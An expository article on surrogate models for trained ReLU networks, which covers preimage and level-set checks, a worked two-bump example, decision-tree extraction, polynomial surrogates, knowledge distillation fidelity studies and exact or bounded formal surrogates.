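# Surrogate networks and preimage checks: when a simpler network can stand in for a trained one

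## Preimages, level sets and surrogate networks

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. The trained network often works well but is hard to understand, because its behaviour depends on all the weights together. One response is to build and study a simpler model, called a surrogate, that behaves much like the network. Engineers have long used surrogates in place of slow simulations, such as those of air flowing over a wing. A surrogate for a neural network replaces something that is already a model, and the aim is usually understanding rather than speed. We call the trained network the original, and write f for the function it computes and g for the surrogate.

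The obvious way to compare f and g is to give both the same inputs and see whether the outputs agree. In a preimage check, we start from an output instead, collect all the inputs that g maps to it, and see what f does with them. The two comparisons can give different results even for very small networks.

### What a ReLU network computes

A feedforward network passes numbers through an ordered series of layers. Each layer consists of units. A unit multiplies every number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation. The most common activation today, according to the survey by Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025), *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

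ReLU(u) = max(0, u)

The ReLU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A unit is active when its output is positive and inactive when it is zero.

Without the activations, the layers would collapse into one weighted sum plus a constant. With ReLUs, the network still acts as such a sum as long as the same units stay active, but the slope changes when the input moves far enough to switch a unit on or off. The graph of the function therefore consists of flat pieces that meet at their edges, which makes the function continuous and piecewise linear. Arora, Basu and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units*, proved the converse, that every continuous piecewise-linear function has a ReLU network that computes it. They also showed that, for a function of a single input with p straight pieces, a network with one hidden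 layer (a layer between input and output) needs at least p − 1 units, and p units always suffice.

### Preimages and level sets

The preimage of a set of outputs under f is the set of all inputs that f maps into that set. *PREMAP* (2024), a paper on approximating preimages, gives the example of a network that steers a car. The preimage of "drive left" is the set of all car positions at which the network steers left.

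When f outputs a single number, the preimage of a value c is called the level set at c. It contains the inputs with f(x) = c, like a contour line on a map. The superlevel set at c is the preimage of all values at or above c, so it contains the inputs with f(x) ≥ c. If f computes a score and a program accepts an input exactly when its score is at least c, the superlevel set at c is the set of accepted inputs.

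Computing a preimage can expose behaviour that forward sampling would find only if someone guessed where to look. Forets and Schilling (2023), in *The inverse problem for neural networks*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to imitate the parabola x²/20, using 100 samples from between −20 and 20, where the parabola is at most 20. They then computed the preimage of the outputs from 100 to 105. The parabola reaches those values when x is between 44.72 and 45.83, or between the matching negative numbers. The network reaches them between 68.46 and 71.48 and between −80.88 and −77.35. Its preimage still has one positive and one negative interval, but both are in the wrong place and they are no longer symmetric.

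### Why many inputs share one output

A network that turns hundreds of pixels into one score has to give many images the same score, because the output has far fewer dimensions than the input. ReLU can also make different inputs share an output, since it sends every negative number to zero.

Suppose we know the outputs of a single layer and want to recover its input. An active unit gives an equation, because its output equals its weighted sum. An inactive unit gives only an inequality, because its weighted sum was zero or less. If the input has n numbers, n independent equations fix it. With fewer, the equations leave some freedom, and the inequalities determine whether the set of possible inputs is bounded. Carlsson (2019), in *Geometry of Deep Convolutional Networks*, lists an empty set, a single point and a whole region as the possible preimages of a layer's output.

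Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks*, found that some preimages in a trained network were single points and others were regions. The network took 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, and its first hidden layer had 3,500 units. If an image activated at least 784 of those units, its preimage could be expected to be a single point. Between 723 and 784 active units, some preimages were bounded and others infinite, and below that range all were infinite. In a smaller network, with 100 units in the first layer, they altered an image of a "3" to look like a "6" or a "4" without changing any of that layer's 100 outputs. Later layers receive only those outputs, so their own outputs were also the same for all three images.

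Not every network loses information in this way. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts almost surely produce different internal states at the last word in the standard kind of language model. They also ran billions of tests on six models and found no collisions. Their proof requires smooth activations, so it does not cover ReLU, and it applies only to the internal state. Many prompts still lead to the same next word when the model picks one from a finite vocabulary, so the size of a preimage depends on which output is considered.

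### What a surrogate is for, and what "simpler" means

Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, give the usual motive: a person can reason with g directly instead of putting queries to f. They separate this from pruning, which trims a model but keeps it within its own class, whereas a surrogate may be a different sort of object altogether. In their general formulation the builder looks for the g that minimises

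L(g, f) + λ R(g)

where L measures how badly g matches f, R measures how complicated g is, and λ sets the exchange rate between them. Nearly all the controversy about surrogates is about what to put in for L. But R is not settled either, because "simpler" has several meanings.

A simpler network can be one with fewer units. Huchette and colleagues list as an open question whether one can find a smaller network that computes exactly the same function as a trained one. Shrinking a network can reduce its accuracy and also restrict the shapes its level sets can take. *Deep, Skinny Neural Networks are not Universal Approximators* (2018) proves that, with two or more inputs, a network whose hidden layers are no wider than its input cannot approximate any function whose level set has a bounded piece, however many layers it has. *ResNet with one-neuron hidden layers is a Universal Approximator* (2018)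 proves a related result for ReLU networks this narrow, that the set of inputs with a positive output has either zero or infinite volume. So if the original network gives a positive output only on a region of finite, nonzero volume, a surrogate this narrow cannot reproduce that region.

A simpler network can have fewer straight pieces or fewer connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models with most weights fixed at zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They then cut each model down to the smallest part that could still do a given simple task, such as closing a quotation with the right mark. Those parts were roughly 16 times smaller than the corresponding parts of ordinary models that predicted text equally well. They also trained sparse models to serve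 as surrogates for existing dense ones, together with "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal states. They describe the results with bridges as preliminary.

A surrogate for a network can also be a decision tree or a logical formula. A decision tree sorts inputs by a sequence of yes-or-no questions, and its complexity can be measured by its depth. For logical formulas, Preto and Finger (2026), in *A polynomial-size logical twin for neural networks*, translate a ReLU network with inputs and outputs between 0 and 1 into Łukasiewicz logic, where truth comes in degrees from 0 to 1. Negation turns a degree a into 1 − a, and "or" adds two degrees and caps the sum at 1, so formulas can do the network's arithmetic. The size of their formula grows only polynomially with the network, whereas with two earlier methods it could grow exponentially. The formula computes exactly the same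 function as the network, but Preto and Finger concede that people may be unable to read it when it is large.

*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) observes that surrogates tend to grow and become harder to read as they become more faithful. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) measures interpretability by computation instead of readability, counting a class of models as more interpretable if a computer can answer questions about its members with less work. By that standard, and under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, tree-like and linear models are more interpretable than multilayer networks, and for some questions shallow networks are more interpretable than deep ones. The definition is sensible for verifying a surrogate by machine but less useful for understanding one.

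### Two bumps and one

An example small enough to check by hand shows what can go wrong. Let the inputs run from 0 to 6. The original f is zero except on two triangular bumps. One starts at x = 0, peaks at 1 when x = 1 and ends at x = 2. The other is narrower and lower: it starts at x = 4, peaks at 0.6 when x = 4.5 and ends at x = 5. Six ReLU units produce this shape:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2) + 1.2 ReLU(x − 4) − 2.4 ReLU(x − 4.5) + 1.2 ReLU(x − 5)

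Each unit switches on at one corner of the graph, and its coefficient is the change of slope at that corner. At x = 4.5 the units of the tall bump contribute 4.5 − 7 + 2.5 = 0, the unit that starts at 4 contributes 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6, and the last two contribute nothing yet. The surrogate g keeps the tall bump and drops the other:

g(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2)

Over the whole number line f has seven straight pieces and g has four, so by the count of Arora and colleagues neither six nor three units can be reduced within a single hidden layer. (On the stretch from 0 to 6 alone, five and two would do.)

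If each network accepts every input that scores at least 0.5, the original network f accepts the interval [0.5, 1.5] and a narrow interval around the second peak, about [4.417, 4.583]. The surrogate g accepts only [0.5, 1.5]. The narrow interval is one sixth of a unit wide in a range of six units, so f and g give the same result on 35/36 of the range, or 97.2%. Their uniform error, the largest gap between their outputs, is 0.6, at x = 4.5. The original accepts every input that the surrogate accepts, but the surrogate misses one of the two accepted regions, so a person who studied only g would not know that f accepts anything near 4.5.

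The 97.2% agreement also depends on the threshold and the input range, which are not properties of either network. At a threshold of 0.7, the accepted sets coincide and agreement is 100%. At 0.3, the missed region widens to [4.25, 4.75] and agreement drops to 91.7%. At the original threshold of 0.5, extending the inputs from 6 to 60 raises agreement to 99.7% because both functions are zero on the added range, even though g matches f no better on the original range.

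### The two directions of a preimage check

F is the set of inputs that f accepts, and G is the set that g accepts. The surrogate-to-original check tests whether f accepts every input in G, that is, whether G ⊆ F. The original-to-surrogate check tests whether g accepts every input in F, that is, whether F ⊆ G. In the example, g passes the first check but fails the second, because G covers only six sevenths of F by length and only one of F's two regions.

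Which failure matters depends on the use. If G ⊆ F, someone who needs inputs that f is certain to accept can draw them from G. But G ⊆ F does not help an auditor rule out that f accepts unexpected inputs, because those inputs lie outside G. G is still easier to compute, because it comes from the simple model, while F is the preimage of a large network and is intractable to compute exactly at scale.

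To check the missing direction from the surrogate's side, one can test whether f rejects every input that g rejects. Any input that f accepts and g rejects is in that set, so in the example this test finds the sliver at once. However, the rejected set is usually the larger one (here it fills five sixths of the range), and the search has to be thorough enough to find a small exception. Requiring agreement on every output value separately is too strict for an approximate surrogate, because if f returned c on every input where g returns c, for every c, then f and g would be the same function. A preimage check on such a surrogate has to select the outputs that matter or allow some margin.

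There are four competing views of what g must have in common with f. The first is that matching outputs on data is enough, so 97.2% agreement might suffice. The second is stricter and requires guarantees that hold on every input, including the sliver. The third compares what the two networks ignore, so an input change that doesn't affect f's output shouldn't affect g's. The fourth is the most demanding and requires g to compute its answers in the same way as f. Matching outputs cannot establish this. For instance, *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) notes that duplicating a hidden unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies leaves the function unchanged. *Circuit Tracing*, a paper on language models, therefore uses a replacement model, which swaps parts of the original for more interpretable components trained to approximate them. The four views differ on whether close outputs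 imply close level sets, how much of a preimage anyone can compute and compare, and which explanations carry over from the surrogate to the original.

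## The view that matching outputs on data is enough

The least demanding of the four views is that a surrogate should be judged by how closely its outputs match the original's on representative inputs, meaning inputs like those the original will receive in use. By this standard, the one-bump surrogate is a good match for the two-bump network as long as inputs near the second bump almost never occur.

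This view has strong points in its favor. Measuring fidelity takes no access to the original's weights, so the same test works for a neural network, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) and a commercial system that outsiders can only query. Anyone can also estimate fidelity with a known margin of error. If f and g agree on all of n inputs drawn independently from the distribution of use, then with 95% confidence they disagree on less than about 3/n of that distribution. Such a test would probably catch the second bump. If inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 6, the chance that 100 random ones all miss the narrow range that only f accepts is about 6%. A defender of the view can add that if real inputs never fall in that range, a surrogate that uses part of its limited capacity on the second bump is worse, because it has less capacity left for inputs that do occur.

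### Growing a tree from queries

The usual method is to choose inputs, query f on each, fit g to the resulting pairs, and measure fidelity on held-out inputs. Because the labels come from f, the builder can label as many inputs as needed, including invented ones.

In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, used this freedom to repair a weakness of ordinary decision trees. Each question in a tree splits the data, so the questions near the bottom rest on very few examples. Their algorithm, TREPAN, makes up the shortage with queries. To choose the question at a node, it generates random inputs that satisfy all the answers on the path down to that node, drawing each feature's value from the spread of that feature in the training data, and then has the network classify them. In their experiments every choice of question used at least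 1,000 inputs. TREPAN always expands next the node n with the largest value of

reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the share of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. The tree therefore grows wherever it can remove the most disagreement. A question may take the form "do at least m of these n conditions hold?", which packs more into each node. A branch stops when nearly all the inputs reaching it belong to one class, and the whole tree stops at 15 questions.

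Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on networks trained for four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins), recognising protein-coding DNA, and identifying the party of members of Congress from their votes. For comparison, they grew trees directly from the training data with C4.5, a standard algorithm. All figures are for held-out examples.

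| Task | Accuracy of network | Accuracy of C4.5 tree | Accuracy of TREPAN tree | Fidelity of TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

On every task, the trees grown from the networks were more accurate than those grown from the data, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. The trees grown from the networks were also smaller. For protein coding, TREPAN used 10 questions on average and C4.5 used 155, though TREPAN's questions were longer. Some of what the networks had learned evidently carried over to the trees. Still, the promoter tree's fidelity was 85.7%, so it and its network gave different answers on one example in seven.

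Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, improved the choice of inputs. TREPAN draws each feature separately, which loses any correlation between features. Bastani and colleagues instead fit a mixture of Gaussians, a sum of several bell-shaped distributions, to the training inputs, and for each node they sample from the part of the mixture that reaches it. Their trees had higher fidelity than those of CART, another standard algorithm, on all 12 problems they tested, though the margins were often small. For neural networks, fidelity was 0.956 against 0.949 on breast cancer, 0.997 against 0.964 on skin disease and 0.842 against 0.820 on prostate cancer.

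Those figures are F1 scores, which come close to a preimage check carried out on a sample. Precision is the share of the inputs accepted by g that f accepts too, so it measures how nearly G ⊆ F holds. Recall is the share of the inputs accepted by f that g accepts too, which measures how nearly F ⊆ G holds. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the two-bump example, precision is 1 and recall is 6/7, so F1 is 12/13, or about 0.92. Plain agreement is 97.2%. F1 is lower because it doesn't count the many inputs that both networks reject. When accepted inputs are rare, F1 is much more informative than plain agreement.

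Bastani and colleagues also proved that, as the number of samples grows, the extracted tree approaches the tree that the same procedure would build from unlimited data. In practice this made the trees more stable. With 20,000 samples, two runs on the same diabetes model shared 67% of their nodes, compared with 25% for an older method. But the theorem does not limit how much that ideal tree can differ from f, so one still has to measure fidelity.

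The best argument for extracted trees may be what people have found with them. The diabetes model was a random forest that sorted patients into high and low risk. Its extracted tree put some patients over 50 with high cholesterol in the low-risk group if they had any of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested this was because these patients had recently seen a doctor, who may have acted on their diabetes risk at the same visit. Using the forest to allocate preventive care would therefore have withdrawn care from people who needed it. Bastani and colleagues then confirmed that the pattern was present in the forest and in the data. The tree supplied a hypothesis and they tested it on the forest, which is a sound way to use a surrogate with imperfect fidelity.

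A feature's absence from an extracted tree is weaker evidence about the original model than its presence. In a companion paper, *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) extracted trees from ten random forests that predicted students' grades on a 20-point scale. Gender appeared in seven of the trees, and the corresponding forests' average predictions for male and female students differed by 0.31 to 0.70 points. In the other three forests the difference was 0.11 to 0.32 points, so they also depended on gender, though less, and their trees did not show it.

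### A polynomial computed from the weights

A fitted tree depends on which inputs the builder sampled. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, avoid sampling by assuming a distribution for the inputs and calculating the best surrogate for that distribution. Unlike TREPAN, their method needs the weights, but they still choose the surrogate by how closely its outputs match, minimising the average squared difference between f and g.

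They start with a network that has one hidden layer,

f(x) = W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where W₁ and W₂ hold the weights, b₁ and b₂ hold the biases, and φ is the activation. The best linear surrogate is an ordinary regression of f(x) on x, and its slopes depend on the covariance between the two. For an arbitrary distribution one would have to estimate that covariance from samples. If x is Gaussian, however, then so is the weighted sum u that enters each hidden unit, and a result known as Stein's lemma gives the covariance exactly:

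Cov(φ(u), x) = E[φ′(u)] × Cov(u, x)

For a ReLU, the derivative φ′ is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not, so its average is the probability that the unit is active. The regression slopes are then W₂PW₁, where P is a diagonal matrix of those probabilities. The best linear surrogate therefore replaces each ReLU with multiplication by the probability that the unit is active, and adjusts the constant. For a quadratic surrogate, Belrose and Rigg add all products of pairs of inputs as extra variables and run the same kind of regression.

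A quadratic can closely fit a single ReLU when the input is standard Gaussian (mean 0, variance 1). The best line is about 0.40 + 0.50x and explains 73% of the variance, meaning that its mean squared error is 27% of the variance of the ReLU's output. The best quadratic is about 0.20 + 0.50x + 0.20x² and explains 97%. However, the quadratic's superlevel sets differ from the ReLU's. At a threshold of 1, the ReLU accepts every x of at least 1, while the quadratic accepts every x above 1.11 and every x below −3.62, because its parabola rises on both sides. A Gaussian input falls below −3.62 between one and two times in 10,000, so on the present view this infinite region of false acceptances hardly counts.

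Belrose and Rigg tested the method on a network with one hidden layer that classifies handwritten digits. The quadratic surrogate explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. Because 784 pixels give more than 300,000 pairwise products, the exact calculation for a realistic distribution was too large. They instead calculated the coefficients in closed form for a standard Gaussian, then improved them by training on samples from a mixture of Gaussians fitted to the digits.

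Belrose and Rigg also tested whether an attack designed on the surrogate would work on the original network. They extracted from the linear surrogate the ten directions in the 784-dimensional space of images that its ten outputs depend on, ranked them by importance, and erased them from the test images one at a time. Erasing all ten must reduce the surrogate to guessing, because its outputs depend on nothing else. The original network did not have to fail too, but its accuracy fell in step with the surrogate's, dropping below 50% after four directions and close to chance after ten, while people could still read the digits. This is better evidence than a fidelity score, because the altered images were unlike those used to fit the surrogate. However, the test covers only one shallow network on an easy task, and Belrose and Rigg acknowledge that calculating anything beyond a quadratic takes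 too much computation for wide layers.

### When a small tree exists at all

A low fidelity score may mean that the builder searched badly or that no small surrogate could have done better. In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) worked out which situations are possible for decision trees. The tree approximates a concept c, a set of inputs such as the set F that a network accepts. Its questions are simple yes-or-no questions from a class H. The error of a tree under a distribution P is the probability that the tree and c disagree on an input drawn from P, or one minus the tree's fidelity. The tree's depth is the largest number of questions on any path.

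Their main theorem assumes that H has finite VC dimension, a standard limit on how flexible a class can be: there is a largest number of points that the questions in H can separate in every possible way. For any such H and any c, exactly one of these statements is true:

1. Trees built from H cannot approximate c to arbitrary accuracy. Under some distribution, every tree has an error above some fixed level.
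2. Trees can reach any accuracy under any distribution, but no function of the accuracy alone limits how deep they have to be.
3. There is a number κ, which depends only on c and H, such that a tree of depth at most κ is enough for every distribution and every level of accuracy.

The surprise is how much this rules out. One would expect concepts for which the depth has to grow slowly as the permitted error shrinks, and for these classes there are none. If any limit on depth holds in terms of accuracy, then a constant limit holds. (When the VC dimension is infinite, the guarantee weakens to a depth that grows with the logarithm of 1/error.)

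Bressan and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a solid ball. If every question in a tree concerns the same coordinate, no tree can approximate the ball, because the tree gives the same answer for points that differ only in other coordinates. If the questions can use any flat boundary at any angle, trees can approximate the ball as closely as desired, but they have to be deeper the closer the data lie to its surface. If there is an empty margin around the ball where no data fall, the surface of a many-sided solid fits inside the margin, and a tree of fixed depth can describe that solid exactly.

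For trees like TREPAN's, whose conditions each test one feature, even the very simple region x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 belongs to the second case. A single ReLU unit can mark out this region, but single-feature conditions cut the plane into rectangles, which can follow a slanted edge only in steps, and the steps must become finer as data crowd towards the edge. If conditions can instead use weighted sums of features, the accepted set of every ReLU network belongs to the third case, because it is a finite collection of flat-sided pieces. But κ may then be enormous, and a person may learn little from a deep tree full of weighted sums. The theorem also concerns only whether a tree exists, and Bressan and colleagues do not address how much data or computation it takes to find one.

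### Students that disagree with their teachers

Even when a perfect surrogate exists, fitting may not find it. The clearest evidence comes from knowledge distillation, a form of query-and-fit in which the surrogate is a neural network. The original network (the teacher) gives a probability for each class, and the surrogate (the student) is trained to output the same probabilities. Engineers use distillation mainly to make models smaller and cheaper to run.

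In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained a student network only on its teacher's outputs. The two had the same architecture, so an exact copy was possible. A small student network for handwritten digits, trained with a very large supply of images, chose the same class as its teacher on over 99% of test images. A 20-layer student trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, agreed with its teacher on only about 77%. When the teacher was instead a group of five larger networks, agreement reached 86% with the best of many ways of varying the training images.

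Stanton and colleagues then looked for the cause. Extra training inputs raised agreement on test images slightly but made it harder for the student to match the teacher on the training inputs themselves. In the 20-layer case, agreement on the training inputs was only 79% after a normal training run of 300 passes through the data, and 83% after 5,000. They then tried starting the student with a blend of the teacher's final weights and random ones. When the teacher's share was 25% or less, training still reached a poor solution. At 37.5%, agreement rose to nearly 100%. This showed that the student was able to represent the teacher, but the training procedure could not find that solution from an ordinary starting point.

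A defender of the view can fairly reply that this is a failure of fitting, and that Stanton and colleagues discovered it by measuring fidelity. But high fidelity doesn't by itself show that a student has learned from its teacher, because two models that are usually right will usually agree, even if neither has learned from the other. A model with 75% accuracy and one with 95% must agree on at least 70% of cases. To allow for this, Stanton and colleagues trained other students on unrelated teachers, and these often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

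The same correction changes how TREPAN's scores look. On the promoter task, the network was right 90.6% of the time and the tree 87.6%. Two classifiers with those accuracies and independent errors would agree on about 80.5% of examples, so the measured agreement of 85.7% is only a modest improvement. On the voting data, the expected agreement is 84.4% and the measured agreement is 95.9%, a much larger improvement.

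Later studies focus on such controls. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained more than 4,000 models on images, sound and text. They compared distilled students with independent networks, which had the same starting weights but learned from the true labels, and with students of a dummy teacher that gave every class the same probability. The gain from a real teacher was often tiny. On photographs of house numbers, an independent network disagreed with the teacher on 4.5% of test images and a distilled student on 4.2%. On spoken commands the gap was larger, 14.4% against 11.4%. When students moved closer to the teacher, they picked up its mistakes more than its correct answers. In one image experiment, agreement on the teacher's wrong answers rose by about 12%, far more than agreement on its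 right ones.

Mason-Williams and colleagues regard this as a safety problem, which it is for anyone who wants to deploy the student. But a surrogate used to study the teacher should copy the teacher's mistakes. Part of the imbalance may also arise because an independent network already agrees with most of the teacher's correct answers, so a student has little room to increase agreement on those.

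Other follow-up studies report results more favorable to distillation. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) gave students only a fraction of the teacher's training data. With a tenth of the CIFAR-100 images, learning from the teacher instead of from labels raised accuracy from 35% to 61%. Across data sets and fractions, the students that gained most in accuracy also gained most in fidelity. This partly revises the conclusion of Stanton and colleagues, though fidelity never reached 100%. In particle physics, *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) reports 30 pairings of teacher and student that classify sprays of particles. Distillation brought the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's in all 30 and cut the divergence between them by more than half on average. The benefit vanished for a student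 with only about a thousand parameters, which ended up as far from its teacher as if it had trained without one.

With language models, we can compare the written reasoning as well as the answers. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled models of up to 7 billion parameters. On one set of arithmetic problems, small students gave the same answer as a 14-billion-parameter teacher up to 94.5% of the time. But on a set of school mathematics problems, a student's accuracy was almost uncorrelated (0.01) with how much its written steps overlapped with the teacher's. Matching answers are therefore not enough if we want to learn from the student how the teacher reaches its answers.

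### Close to the network, worse at the task

A surrogate can match a network's outputs closely and still lose the network's advantage in accuracy over simpler models. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, a linear model to predict the same costs, and a linear surrogate to predict the network's outputs. The surrogate explained 92% of the variance in those outputs. But it explained only 67% of the variance in the costs themselves, compared with 87% for the network and 78% for the linear model trained directly on the costs.

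The network's advantage over the linear model could disappear in the surrogate because the surrogate's error was about as large as that advantage. The network beat the linear model by nine percentage points, and the surrogate left 8% of the network's variance unexplained.

The further drop, from 78% to 67%, is stranger. If the builder fits both linear models by least squares and scores them on the same data, the difference between them equals the best linear fit to the network's errors. Those errors amount to 13% of the variance in costs, and a linear pattern would have to account for 11 of those 13 points to produce the drop. Either the network had a large and simple bias, which the surrogate copied correctly, or the models' training and test data differed enough to distort the comparison. If the network was biased, the surrogate has revealed a real defect in it, which counts in favour of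 fidelity.

Eshbaugh's second experiment avoids this difficulty. Eshbaugh trained a network and its linear surrogate to predict Californian house prices using data from the middle 80% of the income range, then tested both on that range and on the extremes. The surrogate explained roughly 65% of the variance in the network's predictions in both the middle range and the top tenth. It predicted prices worse than the network in the middle range but better in the top tenth. Fidelity did not reveal this reversal because the change was in how well the network's predictions matched actual prices.

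Defenders of the view can accept all of this, because a surrogate is a model of f, and if f is wrong then a good surrogate is wrong in the same way. Eshbaugh accepts that fidelity is informative about the network's behaviour and objects only to treating it as a guide to the task. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026), a theoretical analysis, separates the student's error in imitating the teacher from its error on the task. The two are equal when the teacher matches the true task. As the teacher departs from the task, the task error rises while the imitation error does not change.

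The view is most defensible when the builder states what the surrogate is for and measures the losses that matter for that purpose. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) proposes such a rule for distillation, under which a retained score would no longer be sufficient evidence of success. A report on a surrogate meant for studying which inputs the original accepts would give precision and recall separately, along with how often an independently trained model agrees with the original. Better reporting helps less when the inputs in use drift away from the test inputs, or when someone picks the surrogate that hides an unwelcome feature of the original over others that are equally faithful.

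## The view that a surrogate must come with guarantees on every input

Testing on samples cannot rule out a region like the second bump, where f and g differ but no test input falls. Researchers in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs instead of testing them, therefore want a proof that relates the surrogate g to f on every input in a stated region. The proof may show that g equals f there, that g stays on one side of f, or that the two never differ by more than a known amount.

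This demand makes most sense when someone is searching for bad inputs. An attacker who wants f to accept a forged input does not pick inputs at random, and needs only one input on which f and g disagree, however rare such inputs are. The main objection to this view is that the proofs take a lot of computation, which is true of every construction below.

### From bounds on outputs to bounds on accepted sets

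Suppose that two functions u and o satisfy u(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ o(x) for every x in a region. Then for any threshold c,

{x : u(x) ≥ c} ⊆ {x : f(x) ≥ c} ⊆ {x : o(x) ≥ c}

If u(x) is at least c, then f(x) is too, because f(x) is at least as large as u(x). Likewise, if f(x) is at least c, then so is o(x). The inputs that u accepts are therefore an under-approximation of F, the set that f accepts. The inputs that o accepts are an over-approximation, so an auditor can be sure that f accepts nothing that o rejects. Each inclusion needs only one of the two inequalities, so a lower bound is useful even without an upper one.

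A uniform error of ε is the special case u = g − ε and o = g + ε:

{x : g(x) ≥ c + ε} ⊆ F ⊆ {x : g(x) ≥ c − ε}

Inputs for which g(x) lies between c − ε and c + ε remain undecided, and f and g can disagree only there. (How much of the input space this band fills is a separate matter.)

In the two-bump example, these inclusions hold but are useless. The uniform error is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, so the under-approximation contains only inputs with g(x) ≥ 1.1, and there are none because g never exceeds 1. The over-approximation contains all inputs with g(x) ≥ −0.1, which is every input. No other threshold makes both approximations informative, because the under-approximation is non-empty only for thresholds up to 0.4 and the over-approximation excludes something only for thresholds above 0.6. In general, both can be informative at the same threshold only if the outputs of g span at least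 2ε. Here they span 1, and 2ε is 1.2.

One remedy is to bound the error separately on different parts of the range. The two functions are equal outside the interval from 4 to 5. An auditor therefore knows where to look, because F must consist of [0.5, 1.5] and possibly some points between 4 and 5.

Classifiers with several outputs need a similar margin. If every score of g is within ε of the matching score of f, both choose the same class wherever f's highest score leads the next by more than 2ε. *How to Explain Neural Networks* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2021) defines an explanation of f as an understandable model whose outputs differ from f's by less than δ on every input. It argues that the model also assigns the same classes if δ is small enough, but the proof chooses δ after fixing the input. Near a boundary between two classes, the highest score's lead shrinks to zero, so no single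 positive δ works for all inputs.

### Exact surrogates

An exact surrogate has ε = 0 and leaves nothing undecided. Every ReLU network has one because such networks are piecewise linear. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) uses this property in a procedure called OpenBox, which takes an input, records which hidden units are active, sets the inactive units to zero, and multiplies the weights of all the layers together. The product is a linear classifier that matches the network's output exactly for that input and every other input that activates the same units. These inputs form a convex polytope, a flat-sided region without dents. The network is therefore equivalent to a list of linear classifiers, each with its own polytope.

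The list could be very long, since N units that are each on or off allow 2ᴺ combinations, but many of these never occur. Chu and colleagues trained a network with two inputs and 22 hidden units, which allows about 4.2 million combinations. Its 20,000 training inputs produced only 266 of them.

The guarantee also has a gap, because OpenBox collects only the pieces that training inputs reach and adds others when new inputs arrive. If the training inputs for the two-bump network included none between 4 and 5, the list would contain five of its seven pieces and omit the second bump. Each piece on the list is exact, but whether the list is complete depends on the data, as it does for a fitted surrogate.

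Exact linear pieces can also be hard to read. Chu and colleagues trained small networks to tell coats from pullovers in 784-pixel images and found that the pieces' weights looked cluttered. When they constrained the network's weights during training to be non-negative and mostly zero, the pieces highlighted collars and shoulders, and test accuracy barely changed (86.7% against 86.8%). Because the constraints apply during training, they don't help someone who has to explain a network already in use.

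Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues (2023), in *Towards rigorous understanding of neural networks via semantics-preserving transformations*, find the pieces without any data. They run the network on a symbol x instead of a number and track the weighted sum so far and the conditions under which it holds. At every ReLU, the run splits into two branches. One assumes the unit's input is at least zero and passes it on, and the other assumes it is negative and replaces it with zero. At the end, each branch holds a weighted sum of the original inputs. Together the branches form a decision tree whose tests are linear inequalities. They then merge equivalent parts of the tree and call the result a typed affine decision structure.

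The running example is the distance between two numbers, |x₁ − x₂|, which a network can compute as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁). The two ReLUs give four branches. The branch with both units inactive is impossible, since x₁ would have to be both smaller and larger than x₂, and the branch with both active covers only the line x₁ = x₂. A single comparison is therefore enough, because the distance is x₁ − x₂ if x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₂ − x₁ otherwise.

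These structures can be added and subtracted like ordinary functions. To compare a ReLU surrogate with its original, one builds a structure for each and subtracts one from the other. The result shows whether f and g ever differ by more than ε and, if so, exactly where. For two classifiers, it gives the full set of inputs that they classify differently, which amounts to a complete preimage check in both directions. In the two-bump example, it would return the narrow interval that only f accepts. However, a structure can grow exponentially with the number of units, and subtracting one from another can multiply their sizes.

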